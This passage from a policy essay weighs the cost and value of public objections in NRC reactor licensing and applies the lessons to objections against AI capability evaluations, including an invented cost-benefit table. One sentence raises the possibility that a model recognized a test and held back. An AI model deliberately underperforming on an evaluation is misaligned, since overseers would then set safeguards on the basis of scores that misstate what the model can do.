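The NRC then subtracted the $0.3 million cost of writing the rule. The total is about $690,000 per case, or nearly a fifth of the roughly $3.8 million that everyone together would have spent on each case under the old rules.

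These numbers are rougher than they look because the NRC had limited data on its own staff's hours and none on what companies or objectors spend. It therefore assumed a company works slightly fewer hours than the staff and an objector works half as many as the company. It also warned that the number of cases was very uncertain.

The estimate includes two proposals that, according to National Law Review, the NRC later dropped. One was the early exchange of evidence, which would have added work at the start of a case and saved some later. The other would have required organizations to use lawyers, which is why the objector's hourly cost rises in the table. Without that increase, and with the same hours, objectors would save about $6.7 million instead of $2.7 million.

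The larger problem is that the estimate counts only the time people spend on litigation. It leaves out the value of opening a reactor sooner and the cost of an error missed because the hearing was shorter. Either could easily exceed everything in the table combined. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling its power at $50 per megawatt-hour would earn about $36 million a month. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

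### The jets over Skull Valley

One of the clearest cases of an outsider exposing a weak safety analysis is Utah's challenge to a proposed nuclear storage site. In 1997 a group of utilities applied to store used nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, under a route that Air Force F-16s take to a training range. The state objected that a jet might crash into the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit on the probability of such a crash was one in a million per year.

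The company's estimate was below the limit because it assumed that most pilots would steer away from the site before ejecting. The NRC's staff supported this assumption, but the licensing board rejected it after hearing the evidence. In March 2003 the board put the probability at more than four times the limit and refused to let the project go ahead as it stood.

The state's objection was methodological, and it moved the result across a threshold. Without it, the company and the staff would have agreed on a number that three judges later found unjustified. But the company then argued that a crash probably wouldn't break open a storage cask. After a second hearing, the board accepted this argument by two votes to one in 2005. The NRC issued the license in 2006, but the utilities never built the site.

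Reformers are right that the objection took eight years to resolve and didn't change the final decision. Critics are also right that the decision rested on a cask analysis that the company had to defend only because its first argument failed. Much of the disagreement about hearings is over how much that better analysis was worth.

The Byron plant in Illinois is a similar case. Local groups complained about the quality of the construction, and in January 1984 a licensing board refused the plant an operating license because it lacked confidence in the company's quality checks. After further hearings on the company's reinspection of the work, the board approved the license that October. The objectors had found a real gap in the evidence, although the plant turned out to be acceptable.

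### The accidents that boards wouldn't discuss

Excluded objections that later proved right are harder to find, because usually nobody investigates an objection once it is excluded. The best example is the NRC's old policy on the worst accidents. From 1971, the NRC and its predecessor told companies that their environmental reports needn't discuss accidents in which the reactor core melts, because they considered such accidents extremely unlikely. Boards refused to hear objections about them, and a federal appeals court accepted the policy in 1975.

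In March 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island. The NRC withdrew the policy in June 1980 and began to consider such accidents in its environmental reviews. The objectors had been right that a meltdown was a realistic possibility, but the accident did not confirm their claims about the consequences, because the reactor's containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The generic findings the NRC adopted this year again keep most arguments about the environmental consequences of severe accidents out of hearings, though this time the agency studied those consequences first.

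Other cases are less clear. Massachusetts failed to get a hearing on the risk of fire in used-fuel pools. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC ordered plants to install better instruments to measure the water level in those pools. But it decided in 2014 that moving the fuel out sooner wasn't worth the cost. The state had identified something that needed attention, but the NRC still thinks the state exaggerated the danger.

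Getting a hearing doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on an objection. Residents who sued to close Japan's Hamaoka plant argued that an earthquake could disable its backup generators. In 2007 Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer, testified for the plant's owner that designers couldn't allow for every such combination of failures, and the court ruled against the residents. Four years later, when Madarame was head of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

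### What studies of participation measure

These cases show that outsiders sometimes catch errors and that limits on objections sometimes hide them, but not how often either happens. The cases were chosen because they were memorable, and a list of frivolous contentions would be much longer.

Research on public participation mostly examines whether procedures are fair, rather than whether they catch technical errors. *Just Nuclear*, by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, uses the TerraPower project to assess the fairness of nuclear licensing. It finds the procedures imperfect but reasonably transparent, with many opportunities to take part and more influence for the people with the most at stake. It also finds that nothing in the process specifically addresses the risk that new plants will burden already disadvantaged communities. A procedure could do well on all these measures and still miss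 a mistake in the cooling calculations.

Neither this study nor the NRC's estimate nor Finan's report measures how many errors hearings catch or miss. Researchers could find out by giving a random sample of rejected contentions to independent engineers with full access to the company's data, then counting how many would have changed the analysis. A similar study would cost much less for AI. An agency could pick 50 rejected objections to hacking tests, rerun the tests as the objectors wanted, and publish how often a model crossed its threshold.

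### Low-value litigation or the last adversarial check?

Without that evidence, each side argues from the effects it can see. Reformers see companies paying lawyers to answer contentions that mostly fail. Finan wants boards to apply the admission rules strictly, so that hearings cover only matters that could significantly affect the license. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the industry's own list of proposals, goes further and argues that simpler hearings would improve safety by leaving people more time for significant risks.

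That argument has some force, since an engineer who spends a month answering a complaint about noise has less time to check the emergency cooling. But while the high failure rate of contentions shows that the filter is strict, it doesn't prove that the rejected objections had no value. Boards reject many contentions for being vague, late or unsupported, or for challenging a regulation, and a contention can fail on any of those grounds and still be correct.

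Critics worry that the NRC is weakening its other checks at the same time. *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, by TMIA, a watchdog group formed around Three Mile Island, says the mandatory hearing can no longer test whether the staff's review was adequate because it now comes before that review. In November the agency published a rule limiting its independent committee of safety experts to reviews the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues and will lose its power to recommend new rules and get a response within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17.

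Reformers reply that the staff still review every application independently, that safety standards haven't changed, and that a committee with limited time should spend it on what is new. This is reasonable for the tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because the staff in Skull Valley reviewed the analysis independently and agreed with the company. A contested hearing is the only step where someone has both a strong reason to find flaws and the right to make the company respond.

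The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* support keeping the public's chance to raise concerns, and call for strict standards specifically for contentions that arrive after the record closes. Few critics of such limits would defend a three-year wait for a hearing. The two sides disagree mainly about how to handle an objection that is probably wrong but would matter a great deal if it were right.

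### When is an objection worth hearing?

A simple test for that kind of objection is to compare its expected benefit with its cost. An agency should hear an objection if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that hearing it will change the decision, *H* is the harm that the changed decision would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the delay and the hearing.

Suppose that wrongly releasing the model in the hacking example without extra safeguards would cause $200 million in damage, and that each week of delay costs the developer and its customers $5 million. All figures in this table are invented.

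| Objection | Chance that it changes the decision | Expected benefit | Time to check | Cost of delay | Hear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rejected 14 correct solutions | 80% | $160 million | 1 day | Under $1 million | Yes |
| One attempt per task is too few | 20% | $40 million | 2 weeks | $10 million | Yes |
| The developer tested the wrong risk | 10% | $20 million | 12 weeks | $60 million | No |
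| 100 tasks are too few | 1% | $2 million | 6 weeks | $30 million | No |

The third row's objection, that the evaluation tested the wrong risk, may identify the most serious flaw of the four, but it fails because building a new test would take months. It would pass if the agency heard it while the developer was still training the model, since checking it then might cause no delay. It would also pass if the neglected risk could cause $1 billion of damage, which would raise the expected benefit to $100 million.

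The NRC already uses a rough version of this test in one type of case. After written and oral argument, the board holds an evidentiary hearing only if specific facts are in genuine dispute, the decision is likely to depend on them, and a hearing is likely to settle them. In March the agency asked whether it should use this procedure more widely. But "likely" is a high standard when the possible harm is large. The single-attempt objection is worth hearing if it has more than a 5% chance of changing the decision, because 5% of $200 million is the $10 million that the delay would cost. A board that required a change to be likely would reject the objection even at 20%.

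### What if nobody agrees on the probability?

The test works well when both sides roughly agree on *p*, but in a dispute about method they usually won't. The developer might put the chance that ten attempts would change the result at 2%, which makes the objection worth $4 million and not worth hearing. The objector might say 40%, which makes it worth $80 million. The obvious way to find out who is right is to rerun the evaluation, which is what the objector is asking for.

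The agency also can't safely use the existing score to decide whether an objection matters, because that score comes from the method in dispute. An official might see that a score of 38 is well below 50 and conclude that the objection is unlikely to matter. If the objector is right, however, the 38 is unreliable and can't support that conclusion.

Sometimes a small experiment can resolve this circularity. The laboratory could pick 20 of the 62 tasks that the model failed and give it nine more attempts at each. If the model has a 5% chance per attempt at most of those tasks, as in the earlier calculation, it should solve about seven of the 20. If it can't do them, it will solve none. At AISI's average of $10 per run, the 180 runs would cost about $1,800, and the agency would learn much more about *p* from them than from another round of expert statements. No equally cheap experiment exists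 for the objection that the model recognized the test and held back.

The other numbers are also a problem. If an objector claims that a model could help start a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough to justify a $10 million delay. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in 10 million, so almost any objection would pass if the objector described a big enough disaster. An agency would have to require some evidence for *p* before multiplying it by *H*, which would bring back the kind of threshold the test was supposed to replace.

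Judging objections one at a time can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose ten objectors each identify a different weakness in the test, and each weakness has a 4% chance of changing the decision. At a break-even point of 5%, the agency rejects all ten objections. But if the weaknesses are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would have changed the decision. If a single two-week rerun could check all ten, it would be worthwhile.

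### Thirty-six people

All of this assumes the agency has staff who can estimate a probability or supervise a rerun. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU unit responsible for evaluating AI models had 36 people.

Judging by the NRC's figures, full hearings would quickly overwhelm a unit of that size. Under the old rules, one contested case took the NRC's boards and technical staff about 8,850 hours, or nearly a year's work for five people. Seven such cases at once would occupy almost the entire EU unit, and even under the March proposal it could handle only about ten. The EU has no hearings of this kind, and an AI case might take more or less work than a reactor case, so these figures are only a guide to scale.

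Bigger agencies can run short of staff too. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more positions, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had left were the most experienced. An agency that is short of staff has fewer people to answer objections, but it is also more likely to miss something an outsider would notice.

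A small regulator has reasons both to limit objections and to want more of them. Unpaid outsiders bring expertise it couldn't afford to hire. But in a US nuclear case, each hour an objector spends takes up about four and a half hours of government time. Much of that time goes to deciding who may take part, managing documents, holding hearings and handling appeals, rather than to assessing whether the objection is correct.

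A regulator can cut those hours without cutting the number of objectors. In March the NRC asked for views on replacing contentions with written comments. People would still have had to show standing, but they would have received a decision on their comments without meeting the admission requirements. Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a less drastic change, informal hearings modeled on legislative hearings, which it thinks would take a few months instead of a year or more. The NRC kept contentions in its final rule.

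Written objections would be far easier for the EU unit to handle than hearings. If a specialist spent two days on each one, 100 objections would take about 1,600 hours, or most of one person's working year. An objection like the one about the single attempt could go directly to the $1,800 check.

This would get harder if the number of objections rose from 100 to 10,000, which is quite possible now that anyone can use an AI model to write a plausible technical complaint in minutes. Finan suggests that the NRC use AI tools to flag problems in applications early, and a regulator could use similar tools to group duplicate objections and pick out those with new data. A page limit would also help. Limiting who may object would help much less, because a single well-funded developer or rival could still send thousands of pages, while the only biologist who had spotted a badly chosen comparison group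 might be excluded.
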